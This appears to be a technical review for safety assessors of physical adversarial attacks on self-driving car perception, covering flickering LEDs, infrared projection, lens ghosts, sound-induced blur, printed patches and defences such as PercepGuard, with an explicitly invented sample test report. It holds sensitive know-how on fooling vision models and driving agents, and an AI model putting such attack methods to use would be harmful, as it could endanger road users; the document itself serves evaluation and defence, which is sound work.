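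### Flickering light and the rolling shutter

Many car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image line by line from top to bottom. If a lamp flickers while this happens, some lines receive more of its light than others, and coloured horizontal stripes appear in the image. The stripes can appear even when the lamp flickers too fast for people to notice.

*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect in an attack called GhostStripe, in which a flickering LED lamp lights a traffic sign. *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds further tests and a defence.

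If the flicker does not match the camera's frame rate, the stripes start a little higher or lower in each frame and roll across the image. A shift of 1% of the image height per frame moves them through the whole image in 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. The sign also moves and grows in the image as the car approaches, so even stripes that stay fixed in the image slide across the sign. GhostStripe therefore has to match the camera's timing and track the car's position.

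One version produces steady stripes without touching the car, but the attacker cannot control where they fall on the sign, so the wrong class depends on chance. A second version can aim for a chosen class, but it needs a sensor on the victim car that detects when the camera begins each frame. Guo and colleagues suggest that a dishonest repair shop could install the sensor, whereas most of this research assumes an attacker who works only from outside the car.

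The main outdoor test used a stop sign and a car driving past at about 10 km/h on partly cloudy days. The researchers counted the frames with any wrong class and, separately, the frames with the same wrong class. For the second version, "the same wrong class" means the one the attacker chose, "priority road".

| Version | Frames with any wrong class | Frames with the same wrong class | Same wrong class, best run |
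|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker without matched timing | 54.5% on average | 22.4% on average | Not given |
| Matched timing, class left to chance | 81.5% on average | About 50% on average | Over 94% |
| Matched timing, chosen class | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% on average | Over 97% |

The often-quoted 94% therefore comes from the best run of the version that does not control which wrong class appears. In an average run, the most common wrong class appeared in only about half the frames. Without matched timing, more than half the frames were misclassified, but the labels kept changing.

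The attack weakened with distance. When the camera first captured the whole sign, about 30 m away, the classifier assigned the chosen class to 46.7% of frames, compared with more than 80% within 25 m. Speeds between 10 and 30 km/h made no noticeable difference. In laboratory tests, longer exposure times blurred the stripes together until the targeted attack failed completely. Strong ambient light washed out the stripes, and the researchers say not to expect success where direct sun shines on the sign. In bright conditions, the attack also lost strength sooner on reflective signs than on matt ones. The targeted version was much less effective on a classifier it was not computed for.

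GhostStripe changed only the class of signs, which are convenient targets because they are flat and stand still in places the attacker can measure beforehand. In the system it attacked, a detector found the sign and cut it out of the image, and a separate network classified the cut-out. GhostStripe fooled the classifier but had almost no effect on the detector. For vehicles, the detector usually assigns the class itself. The researchers attacked a detector only in simulation, where they tried to hide the sign. That attack was less effective and needed sharper stripes.

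GhostStripe is good evidence that an attacker can stabilise a light effect while a car moves, but very weak evidence that such an effect can make a vision system misclassify a car as a pedestrian.

An assessor should find out whether the camera has a rolling shutter. A global shutter exposes all lines at once, so flicker cannot create stripes. With a rolling shutter, the assessor should look for horizontal colour bands in the raw frames. A simple check for such bands detected 95.9% of the affected sign images in the outdoor recordings and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of the clean ones. A second camera with different timing also helps, provided the system does not simply rely on the first.

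### Infrared light

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Many car cameras have no filter to block it, because filters cost money, reduce performance in low light and make lane markings harder to detect. An attacker can therefore use near-infrared light to mark an object with a pattern that appears only in the camera's image.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, by Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, describes projecting near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs. It was presented at a security conference in February 2026. The pattern does not flicker and stays in one place on the sign, so the attacker does not have to follow the car or match the camera's timing. The attacker also needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not its parameters. The researchers report that the equipment costs less than $50.

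A car with a camera drove past the signs, starting 30 m away. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| Intended result | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a much lower one | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong class | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 79.8% | 85.7% |

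The researchers describe the sequence of frames in one recording, where the attack produced the chosen class in all but one of 163 frames. Wherever that failure fell, the class stayed wrong for at least 81 frames in a row, or 2.7 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is longer than most of the trackers discussed earlier need. Of the physical tests described here that aimed for a chosen class, this is the clearest case of a class staying wrong while the car moved.

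Ambient light is the main limit on this attack. The stationary tests took place at about 1,000 lux, while Man and colleagues assume 40,000 lux for daytime. In simulation, the success rate for getting a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign fell from 76% in near darkness to about 1% at 5,000 lux with one classifier. With another, it fell from 98% to 26%. An infrared filter on the camera should block most of the effect.

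Zimmer and colleagues told Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi about their findings, but they did not test any manufacturer's recognition software. They also did not try to change the class of a vehicle. As with GhostStripe, the class changes happened in a network that receives a cut-out of the sign. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) has the same restriction. It also targets traffic signs, using an infrared display whose pattern an attacker can change and trigger remotely.

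An assessor can check the sensor's data sheet for infrared sensitivity, or point an ordinary infrared source at the camera to see whether it shows up. If the camera detects infrared, a test on vehicles is worthwhile even though nobody has published a success rate for vehicles. The test should cover dusk and night, when there is the least other light to mask the infrared.

### Light aimed at the lens

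Bright light that enters a camera can bounce between the surfaces of its lenses and produce ghosts, pale shapes that appear away from the light source. The camera's automatic exposure also darkens the rest of the image in response, which makes the ghosts stand out. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used a projector to shape the light so that the ghosts formed patterns that an image classifier mistook for something else. They tested the attack on three cameras, indoors and outdoors. Its success rate reached 100% under some conditions, including when the attacker chose which wrong class the classifier should report, but it depended on the distance between the projector and the camera.

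Keeping the effect steady while the car is moving would be hard. A ghost's position depends on the angle at which light enters the lens, so even a small turn of the car moves the ghost in the image. The attacker must also keep the beam on a small, moving lens. *GhostImage* acknowledges that aiming at moving targets is generally difficult, although it cites earlier systems that track cameras.

The ghost must also fall on the right object. The researchers assumed in their experiments that the detector would crop a region of the image containing the ghost. They concede that nothing guarantees this, but they think an attacker could design a ghost that the detector would include. For a car ahead, the ghost would have to stay inside that car's box from frame to frame. No experiment included a moving vehicle whose class changed and stayed wrong.

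The light source may be visible in the picture, so an assessor can look for it. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes a defence that checks whether a ghost overlaps a detected object. An assessor should keep the raw frames from any test and check whether a wrong class coincides with a bright spot or a sudden change in exposure.

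### Sound that shakes or blurs the image

Sound can affect a camera in two ways. Some cameras stabilise their images with motion sensors, and sound at the right pitch makes these sensors register movement that isn't there. When the camera compensates for this false movement, it blurs the picture. Sound can also shake a loosely mounted lens directly, even in a camera without stabilisation.

In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) studied low-pitched sound using a webcam attached to a loudspeaker. They pointed the webcam at a monitor and filmed 100 still photographs for three seconds each per tone. At the most disruptive pitches, the share of YOLO11's detections with a confidence of at least 0.5 fell by nearly 10%. The detector missed some objects, mislabelled others and reported some that weren't there. In two examples, it labelled a stretch of road and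 a traffic light as persons.

These examples resemble the error in the highway case, but the researchers did not choose the wrong class or report how long it lasted. They argue that low-pitched sound travels farther than the ultrasound used in earlier attacks. Their experiment did not involve a vehicle, and because they attached the camera to the speaker, it cannot confirm that the attack works from a distance.

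Blur alone gives an attacker little control over which class the detector reports. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines blur with a printed patch, computed to have no effect in a sharp image but to mislead the detector when a particular blur appears. An attacker could leave the patch by the road and activate it for one car only.

The researchers drove a small test vehicle with a smartphone as its camera towards the patch, usually at 5 km/h, and reported the best stretch of 50, 100 or 150 consecutive frames from each drive. When the attacker knew the detector, a real stop sign went undetected in all of the best 150 frames (5 seconds), and a nonexistent one appeared in 86.4% of the best 150 on average. The frames in which the nonexistent sign appeared may not be consecutive, and both results exclude the less successful parts of each drive. With the same sound but no patch,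 the real stop sign went undetected in only 3.3% of the best 150 frames.

The sound source had to be close. From the roadside, both attacks worked almost perfectly up to 5 m, but at 7 m the success rates for the best 50 frames dropped to 70% for hiding the sign and 48% for creating one. A car at highway speed covers 5 m too quickly for the attack to last. Zhu and colleagues also tested a source in a car following about 1 m behind the victim, and one inside the victim car.

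None of these driving tests changed the class of a vehicle. Zhu and colleagues tested class changes only on image classifiers in simulation, where average success ranged from 73.8% to over 95% depending on the network. Success varied even more by target class. With one network, it was above 99% for "traffic light" and 0.04% for "trolleybus". An average over many target classes is therefore a poor guide to how often one particular change, such as from car to pedestrian, would succeed.

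Sound can push a camera steadily in one direction if the camera hangs in a motorised mount. *Banshee* (2026) used this effect on a commercial drone to make its tracker switch to another target. The attack changes which object the drone follows, not the object's class. Unlike the drone's camera, the cameras in Man and colleagues' model of a self-driving car are fixed in place.

A tester assessing this kind of attack should first check whether the camera has image stabilisation. If it does not, a vibration test shows whether the lens or housing resonates. The camera should be tested in its real bracket behind the windscreen, because a webcam on a loudspeaker may vibrate quite differently.

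### The routes side by side

In the table, "range" is the distance covered by physical tests, and the last column shows only whether the attack can change a vehicle's class.

| Route | Steadiness | Range | Conditions | Knowledge needed | Evidence for vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern on the vehicle | High, since it moves with the vehicle | Toy cars at short range | Enough light to see the pattern | The detector or a similar one | Moderate for car to bus, none for car to person |
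| Plain picture on a screen | At least three frames in 63% of attempts | 1 to 10 m | Night or indoors | None | Moderate for adding a person, weak for replacing the truck |
| Computed patch on a screen | At least three frames in 52% of attempts | 1 to 10 m | Night or indoors | The detector's parameters and earlier frames | The most direct for truck to person, but from few attempts |
| Computed patch from a projector | At least three frames in 27% of attempts | 1 to 10 m | Night or indoors, with constant refocusing | The detector's parameters and earlier frames | Weak |
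| Flickering light | High with matched timing, otherwise low | Best within 25 m | Rolling shutter, short exposure, no direct sun | The camera's specifications and access to the classifier, plus access to the car for a chosen class | None, signs only |
| Infrared light | High, with one failure in 163 frames in one run | Up to 30 m | No infrared filter, weak daylight | The outputs of the classifier or a similar one | None, signs only |
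| Light aimed at the lens | Probably low on a moving car | Success depends on distance | Precise aim, ghost on the right object | The camera's optics and the classifier | None on the road |
| Low-pitched sound alone | Unknown, class not controlled | Camera attached to the speaker | A camera that resonates | The pitches that disturb the camera | None |
| Sound with a printed patch | High in the best stretch of each drive | Sound source within about 5 m | Image stabilisation, low speed | The camera model and the detector or a similar one | None on the road, classes changed only in simulation |

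## Test whether the whole car reacts

Nearly all the published success rates for attacks that change a vehicle's detected class come from running a detector on images, without any driving software. To find out whether a car would brake, a tester has to run the rest of the system too.

### Four levels of test

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames | Whether the detector outputs the chosen class | Whether the error lasts | Per-frame success rate at each distance, with and without the attack |
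| Recorded video with the tracker running | Whether the track takes on the wrong class | How the car's reaction changes the attack | Longest run of wrong frames, share of tracks relabelled |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether the car brakes, and whether the attack still works as the gap widens | How a real camera would see the pattern | Braking compared with an unattacked run, collisions |
| Real car on a closed track | Whether the attack works with real light, lenses and sensors | Rare outcomes and, on a commercial car, usually the reason for a reaction | The same as in simulation, plus the number of runs and the conditions |

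Recorded video doesn't change when the car brakes, so a test on video filmed at a steady 40 m will miss that a pattern fails at 60 m. In a closed-loop test, the attack may make the car fall back far enough that the pattern stops working.

Cars also brake for ordinary reasons, so the tester should repeat the same drive without the attack and report the difference in peak deceleration and in speed lost. Collisions should include those from behind, which are the main danger in the highway example. Standard benchmark scores can leave out needless braking. The driving score in *AD²* deducts points for collisions and for running red lights and stop signs, but not for braking without a reason. A car that stopped on a highway for five seconds and then drove on could keep a perfect score if nobody hit it.

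The number of runs matters as much as the attack's success rate. If the car doesn't react in any of ten runs, the true success rate could still be 26%, because an attack that works 26% of the time would fail all ten runs about 5% of the time. If the car doesn't react in any of three runs, the true rate could be 63%.

### Two pedestrians taken for a stop sign

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) showed a classification error bringing a car to a full stop in the CARLA driving simulator. Unlike in the highway example, they wanted the car to mistake pedestrians for a stop sign.

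The researchers started from a picture of a red camellia, which resembles a stop sign in colour and shape, and computed changes that made the YOLOv5 detector detect it as a stop sign. This worked on 32.57% of test images, compared with 0.66% for the unaltered flower. In the simulator, the car stopped when the pattern was on a signpost, or on a pedestrian enlarged until the pattern was as big as a real sign. The pattern was too small on a normal-sized T-shirt, so they split it between two pedestrians, placed so that the halves lined up from the camera's viewpoint.

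The car ran Simlingo, an end-to-end agent that uses a language model to interpret the camera image. Of the 27 agents available to the researchers, only Simlingo stopped properly at stop signs. They did not compute the pattern on Simlingo, so the attack also had to transfer to an unknown model.

All runs took place at one intersection, where the researchers had removed the stop sign. The pedestrians either stood still on the pavement or walked at about the speed of the slow-moving car. A run counted as a success only if the car stopped completely while Simlingo was reporting a stop sign. The table shows successes out of ten runs.

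| Picture on the T-shirts | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole flower | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole computed pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Left half of the flower | Not tested | 0 | 3 |
| Left half of the pattern | Not tested | 0 | 3 |
| Right half of the flower | Not tested | 0 | 2 |
| Right half of the pattern | Not tested | 0 | 2 |

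Walking clearly made a difference. Across all seven rows, the car stopped in 19 of the 70 runs with two walking pedestrians and in none of the 70 with two standing ones.

The evidence for the computed pattern is much weaker. It stopped the car five times, compared with three for the plain flower. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.65, which is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. Even when the computed pattern is compared with the plain T-shirts, the p-value is 0.14. The researchers applied this test to Simlingo's outputs but not to the stops. Their results support the claim that two people walking beside a car in flower-print T-shirts can stop it, but not the claim that the adversarial part of the print matters.

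The location also helped the attack. Even with no pedestrians in sight, Simlingo reported a stop sign six times per run on average, apparently because it associates intersections with stop signs. A highway lacks this cue to stop.

### Why some errors stopped the car and others did not

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that walking kept the pattern in view, so repeated stop-sign reports slowed the car before it reached the intersection and little more was needed to stop it. Their speed curves fit this explanation, but they call it only plausible and did not vary how long the pattern stayed visible.

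The number of wrong outputs cannot explain whether the car stopped. With the whole pattern on two standing pedestrians, Simlingo reported a stop sign 25.8 times per run and never stopped for it. With the pedestrians walking, it reported one 22.3 times per run and stopped in half the runs. The timing of the reports and the car's speed when they came may have mattered. The longest streak of consecutive reports would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give it. The researchers also concede that the pedestrians made the car more cautious.

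The paper does not explain why some attacks that scored high at model level did not stop the car. Part of the reason may be that the score divides the number of stop-sign reports by the number of pedestrian reports. One standing pedestrian with the plain flower scored 5.81 and never stopped the car, while two walking pedestrians with the right half of the pattern scored 2.84 and stopped it twice. The plain flower on two walking pedestrians had the highest score, 25.55, but was worse at stopping the car than the computed pattern, which scored 13.93. With no pedestrians, the score was 15. The score rises whenever Simlingo reports few pedestrians, whether or not it reports more stop signs, so it is a poor guide to whether the car will stop.

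### When other software overrules the network

Even an error that lasts long enough may not change how the car drives. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software. They knew the parameters of each agent's neural network and left the agents' code unchanged. They computed road patches to alter the driving output directly, so no object had to be misclassified.

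Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. One agent, TCP, stopped in each of three repetitions. It drove past a patch of random noise and past one computed without allowing for the CARLA simulator's colours and lighting. The researchers had switched off lighting effects on the patches because the simulated daylight bleached them, so a printed patch might work less well in real sunlight.

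Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane failed at first. They changed the direction of the path that TCP's network planned, but when that path points too far away from the next GPS target on the route, TCP steers towards the target. With this rule switched off, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. A second agent, NEAT, steered normally even without its own rules. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the controller that turns NEAT's planned path into steering commands.

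They also replaced the network's intended direction with a constant left turn, and the cars still stayed in their lane. This test is useful to an assessor because if the worst output the network could produce doesn't change how a car drives, no patch can succeed through that output. Man and colleagues' label rewriting in Apollo works on the same principle.

Rules like these probably block steering errors more often than false stops, because a GPS route determines where a car goes but doesn't require it to keep moving. Autoware's limit on deceleration, however, can cancel a false stop. An assessor should look for such rules in the software and repeat any failed attack with them switched off to find out what protected the car.

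### Disturbing only some of the frames

AD² disturbed the camera images of two end-to-end agents in CARLA in every frame, every 4th frame or every 11th frame. The simulation ran at 20 frames a second, so every 11th frame means about twice a second. The agents' other sensors, including lidar, worked normally.

The table shows the results for simulated blur of the kind that sound can cause in a stabilised camera. A perfect score is 100.

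| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Transfuser had driven flawlessly, but blurring two frames a second was enough to make it collide with other vehicles twice. Each collision multiplies the score by 0.6, which brought its score down to 36.

The scores are less reliable than they look because they all come from one 1,130 m route, apparently with a single run per setting, and one collision can remove up to half the score. Interfuser lost points without any attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. With every 11th frame blurred, it finished the route but ran a red light. In three settings with simulated electromagnetic interference, it scored a perfect 100, higher than without an attack. Blurring every frame clearly does damage, but measuring the effect of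 occasional disturbances would require repeated runs.

If the result holds up, an attacker doesn't always need consecutive frames. But the disturbances in AD² had no target class, and any bad driving counted as success. Transfuser also computes its path directly from camera and lidar data, so a bad frame can change the path without getting through a tracker first.

In a modular car, an attack that works only in every 4th frame would fail if the tracker needs several wrong labels in a row, or a majority of wrong labels, before it changes an object's class. The attack could still do harm if the tracker uses only the latest label or discards an object's history whenever the label changes. Whether an attack needs consecutive frames therefore depends on the tracker. For an end-to-end car, the assessor should test continuous and intermittent disturbances separately, and repeat each test often enough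 to distinguish the disturbance's effect from ordinary variation.

(AD² also presents a network that detects such disturbances. It recognised every test image from the three attacks it was trained on, but the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.)

### The case against attacks on components

Sceptics have good evidence that an attack can often fool a detector and still fail to change how the car drives. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs from published attacks designed to hide the signs from detectors. They filmed the signs on a real road and measured how often detectors found them at each distance. Then they ran a complete driving system in a simulator, where it approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, and dropped the same share of detections that the detectors had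 missed on the road.

The five combinations of attack and detector succeeded in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases when tested on the detector alone, but the car never ran the stop sign in the simulator. The attacks worked well when the sign was far away and badly when it was close, so the tracker had picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. For example, a car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop, and under one attack the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

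The highest success rate, 71.2%, is only 4.8 percentage points above the 66.4% that the same formula gives for a sign with no attack on it. The formula averages nine distance bands from 4 to 45 m and counts every missed sign as a success for the attack. The detector, YOLOv2, found neither the attacked sign nor the normal one beyond 20 m. Between 10 and 15 m, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the normal one.

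Tests on commercial cars support the same conclusion. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent car models from leading brands past altered stop and speed limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the patterns on the signs using other detectors. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both with the stop sign on the same car model, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between academic models.

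One likely reason is that some cars store the signs they detect. The researchers showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still had the sign stored. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work during the entire approach, because the car can store the sign during a single lapse.

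Suppose an approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack works in stretch i with probability f_i. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

hiding a real sign: f_1 · f_2 · … · f_m

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − f_1)(1 − f_2) … (1 − f_m)

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, hiding succeeds in all five 3.1% of the time, and a false sign appears in at least one 96.9% of the time. If an attack always fails in the first of two stretches and always works in the second, hiding never succeeds and a false sign always appears, though a conventional average gives 50% for either aim.

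The number of stretches is m = d/(v · t), where d is the distance at which the detector first finds the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to store a sign. With d = 30 m, v = 13.4 m/s (30 mph) and t = 0.5 s, m is about 4.5. Halving the speed doubles m, which makes hiding the sign even harder.

The highway example is more demanding because the attacker needs one particular wrong class, on a moving car and at highway distances, and the planner must then command hard braking. The monitor tests are the closest to this example on a real road, but they took place at no more than 10 m, with no driving software running. A sceptic can fairly point out that nobody has tested the attack at any of the later stages.

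### What the sceptical results leave out

The stop-sign attacks failed partly because their designers did not account for how a car approaches and stops at a sign. Wang and colleagues recomputed the attacks for the distances between where the detector first finds the sign and where the car can no longer stop. They also weighted the sign's sizes in the image by how often a camera would record them during an approach. These changes raised the share of trials in which the car ran the stop sign by around 70 percentage points on average. The largest increase, from 0% to 100%, was at 35 mph with YOLOv5. At 25 mph, the redesigned attack on YOLOv5 failed, and an extra adjustment raised the share to only 10%.

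The original 0% also depended on the car's brakes. With YOLOv5 at 35 mph and Apollo's tracker settings, the original attack failed in every run if the car could brake at 6 m/s², but worked in 20% of runs if it braked at only 3.4 m/s². With settings from Autoware.AI, an older version of Autoware, the attack worked in 50% of runs at the gentler braking rate. The car needs about 20 m to stop at 6 m/s² and 36 m at 3.4 m/s². The attack hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 30 m but hardly ever within 20 m, so a car that braked gently needed to see the sign at a distance where the attack worked.

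The simulator may also have made hiding harder than it would be on a road, because it dropped detections independently in each frame. In real driving, misses cluster, so long runs of them are more likely.

At least one older attack did work. A published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer led to collisions with the pedestrian in about 47% of simulated runs in its original form, and in about 82% after redesign.

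Attacks can still affect the whole car when it uses lidar as well as cameras. *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024) describes a traffic cone whose shape was altered so that neither camera nor lidar would detect it. In 100 simulated runs with Apollo, the crash rate was 100% with the altered cone and 0% with an ordinary one. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues) describes an attack that caused crashes in Apollo by flooding the tracker with false objects until perception fell behind. Its abstract gives a crash rate of about 95% and its introduction 70%, compared with 30% for earlier attacks of this kind.

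The tests on commercial cars also have limits. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph and judged success by the sign display on the dashboard, so their tests don't show whether any car would have braked. An attack that failed three times in a row could still have a fairly high success rate. One of the two successful attacks had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, so laboratory rates can also underestimate how well an attack works on commercial cars.

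The system's memory of earlier detections can help or hinder an attacker who wants a car taken for a pedestrian. If the system keeps the first class it was confident in, the attacker has to fool the detector from the first sighting on. If it remembers any pedestrian it has seen, fooling the detector briefly may be enough. The commercial results do not show which is more likely, because signs stay in one place and can be remembered by location, which makes little sense for moving traffic.

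On balance, the sceptics are right that a detector's error rate is a poor guide to what the car will do. But the redesigned attacks show that these errors can still cause harm in a complete system. Most of the evidence on both sides concerns hidden objects or signs, so it doesn't settle whether making a detector label a car as a pedestrian is dangerous.

### A sample test report

Suppose a tester runs a modular driving system in a closed-loop simulation. The ego vehicle follows another car at 40 km/h, with a third vehicle behind. The tester counts a run as "braked" if the ego vehicle slows by at least 10 km/h compared with a reference drive. The numbers below are invented.

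| Condition | Frames labelled "pedestrian" | Longest run (median) | Runs in which the tracker output "pedestrian" | Runs in which the car braked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No pattern | 0.1% | 1 frame | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| B. Ordinary picture of the same size and colours | 2% | 3 frames | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| C. Attack pattern | 64% | 41 frames | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| D. Attack pattern, class corrected to "car" before the planner | 63% | 39 frames | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
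| E. No pattern, class changed to "pedestrian" before the planner | 0.1% | 1 frame | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

In row C, the class was wrong in 14 runs and the car braked in 11. The tester can't conclude from this row alone that the wrong class caused the braking, because the pattern might also have distorted the box around the car ahead, making the system judge that car to be closer than it was.

Row D tests whether the wrong class causes the braking. The pattern is still present and the tracker still makes the same mistake, but the prediction module and the planner receive the correct class. The car braked in three runs, compared with 11 when they received the wrong class. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference, so the wrong class very probably caused most of the braking. The remaining three runs could be due to chance or another effect of the pattern.

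Row E shows how the planner reacts to a wrong class that stays the same in every frame. The car didn't brake in three of these runs, so even a perfect attack would sometimes fail. If the car had braked no more in row E than in row A, the tester could have ruled out needless braking from a lasting wrong class in this scene. That result wouldn't have ruled out a failure to brake when the car ahead slows down.

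The report should also break down row C run by run. Suppose the car braked in 10 of the 14 runs in which the track became a pedestrian, and in 1 of the other 6. The tester should check that in those 10 runs the braking began after the class had changed. A fair summary would then be: "The pattern changed the track's class in 14 of 20 runs. The car braked in 11, compared with 1 without the pattern. With the class corrected, it braked in 3." The report should add how hard the car braked, whether the vehicle behind hit it, and the speeds and distances at which this happened.

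Rows D and E require access to the software. On a commercial car, the tester can usually run only A, B and C, and can conclude that the car reacted to the pattern, but not that it mistook another car for a pedestrian. The same applies to an end-to-end system without an explicit class. Row B matters more in these cases, because *Dynamic Deception* showed how much an ordinary picture can affect a car.

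### Whether anyone has shown the highway stop

None of the experiments described so far shows the complete highway example, a physical attack on a complete driving system. Man and colleagues tested the driving in Apollo and separately tested the detector with a monitor on a truck.

The survey by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues of 21 papers that report effects on the whole vehicle contains no such case either. Its examples of needless braking have other causes: projected images of people or signs, objects that fool lidar, lasers aimed at the lidar sensor, and malware. The survey's literature search ended in January 2024, so a later demonstration may exist.

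The most similar attack is probably ControlLoc, from Wang's dissertation, which uses a patch or a monitor on the back of a vehicle. It needs to succeed in only a few frames, and it moves the vehicle's tracked position instead of changing its class. Wang tested the patch outdoors and separately measured collisions and needless emergency stops with Apollo in a simulator. Running both kinds of test on an attack that changes a car's class to pedestrian would be a large step forward, though a full demonstration would also need a closed test track, a complete driving system in the following car, and highway speeds and following distances.

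## Check the class against the object's movement and parts

A car that the detector labels "pedestrian" still drives like a car, and its wheels and bumper are still in view. Several defences look for this mismatch between the label and the object's movement or parts. They check the perception software's output instead of searching the image for a patch, so they can work regardless of how the attacker disturbed the camera. Their published detection rates are often above 95%, but the rates fall when the attacker knows the defence, and false alarms may be too frequent for everyday traffic.

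### How PercepGuard infers a class from boxes

Man and colleagues tested the PercepGuard defence against their own car-to-person attack. PercepGuard infers an object's class from the shape and movement of its tracked boxes, without using the picture inside them, and compares the result with the detector's class.

The inference comes from a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary of the earlier steps forward. Its input in frame i is the box b_i = (x_i, y_i, h_i, w_i), with each value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Three things happen in every frame:

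1. The network updates its summary, g_i = R(b_i, g_{i−1}), where R is the same learned function each time.
2. A final layer turns g_i into a confidence for each class. The class with the highest confidence is c′.
3. If the track has enough boxes and c′ differs from the detector's class c, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

The network learned from labelled tracks in the BDD100K driving videos. In those videos, a car ahead tends to stay near the centre of the image. A pedestrian on the pavement often appears near the centre when far away and drifts to the side as the ego vehicle approaches. Pedestrians also have taller, narrower bounding boxes than cars.

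Accuracy stopped improving after four or five boxes. Man and colleagues equate five frames with 0.17 seconds, assuming 30 frames a second. But at their recordings' actual frame rate, the first and fifth boxes were 0.8 seconds apart. Objects had much more time to move, so the experiment does not show that 0.17 seconds is enough.

### A "person" who stays ahead at 40 mph

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) and the detector reports a person 30 m ahead, in the centre of the image. Since size in the image is inversely proportional to distance,

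h_2 / h_1 = d_1 / d_2

where h_1 and h_2 are the heights of the box at distances d_1 and d_2. If a real person were standing there, the ego vehicle would come 14.3 m closer in 0.8 seconds and the box would grow by a factor of 30/15.7, or about 1.9. For someone running away at 3 m/s, the factor would still be about 1.7. If the box keeps its size, the object must be moving at the ego vehicle's own speed, which no pedestrian can do.

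This reasoning requires the ego vehicle's speed, because a centred box of constant size also fits a pedestrian standing in front of a stopped car. A network that reads only boxes must use their shape to distinguish the two cases, and an attacker may be able to change that shape.

The check also takes time. At 30 frames a second, five frames span only 0.13 seconds, during which the standing person's box would grow by about 9%. Ordinary jitter in the detector's boxes could hide much of that growth. A car with a faster camera could feed the network every sixth frame, but then the check would again take most of a second.

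### What PercepGuard catches

The table shows the share of successful car-to-person attacks that set off an alarm. The first five rows come from BDD100K and the last two from the CARLA simulator, where the network also received the ego vehicle's velocity and the object's relative velocity.

| Attacker | Data the network reads | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the defence, any patch size | Boxes | 99.6% to 100% |
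| Adaptive, 20-pixel patch | Boxes | 98.7% |
| Adaptive, 40-pixel patch | Boxes | 90.3% |
| Adaptive, 60-pixel patch | Boxes | 85.7% |
| Adaptive, can alter everything except the sky | Boxes | 42.4% |
| Adaptive, 60-pixel patch | Boxes and velocities | 99.4% |
| Adaptive, can alter everything except the sky | Boxes and velocities | 96.9% |

An attacker who ignores the defence changes the label but leaves the box much as it was, so almost every attack causes an alarm. An adaptive attacker adds a term to the attack objective that pushes PercepGuard's network towards classifying the object as a "person", mainly by making the box taller and narrower. The attacker has little room to do this with a small patch and more with a large one. With the largest patch, PercepGuard missed 14.3% of the successful attacks, so 12.6% of all attacked objects got a false class without an alarm.

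If the attacker can alter everything except the sky, the detector's box can also drift away from the real car and start moving like a pedestrian's. This explains the fall to 42%. By the researchers' formula, about 51% of the attacked objects would then escape detection, but they report 62.7%.

With the velocities added, the network can use the fact that the "person" is travelling at road speed, and the detection rate returns to 99%. It is unclear how much of the improvement over 86% comes from the velocities, because the dataset also changed and the CARLA network had to distinguish only vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs, instead of five kinds of road user.

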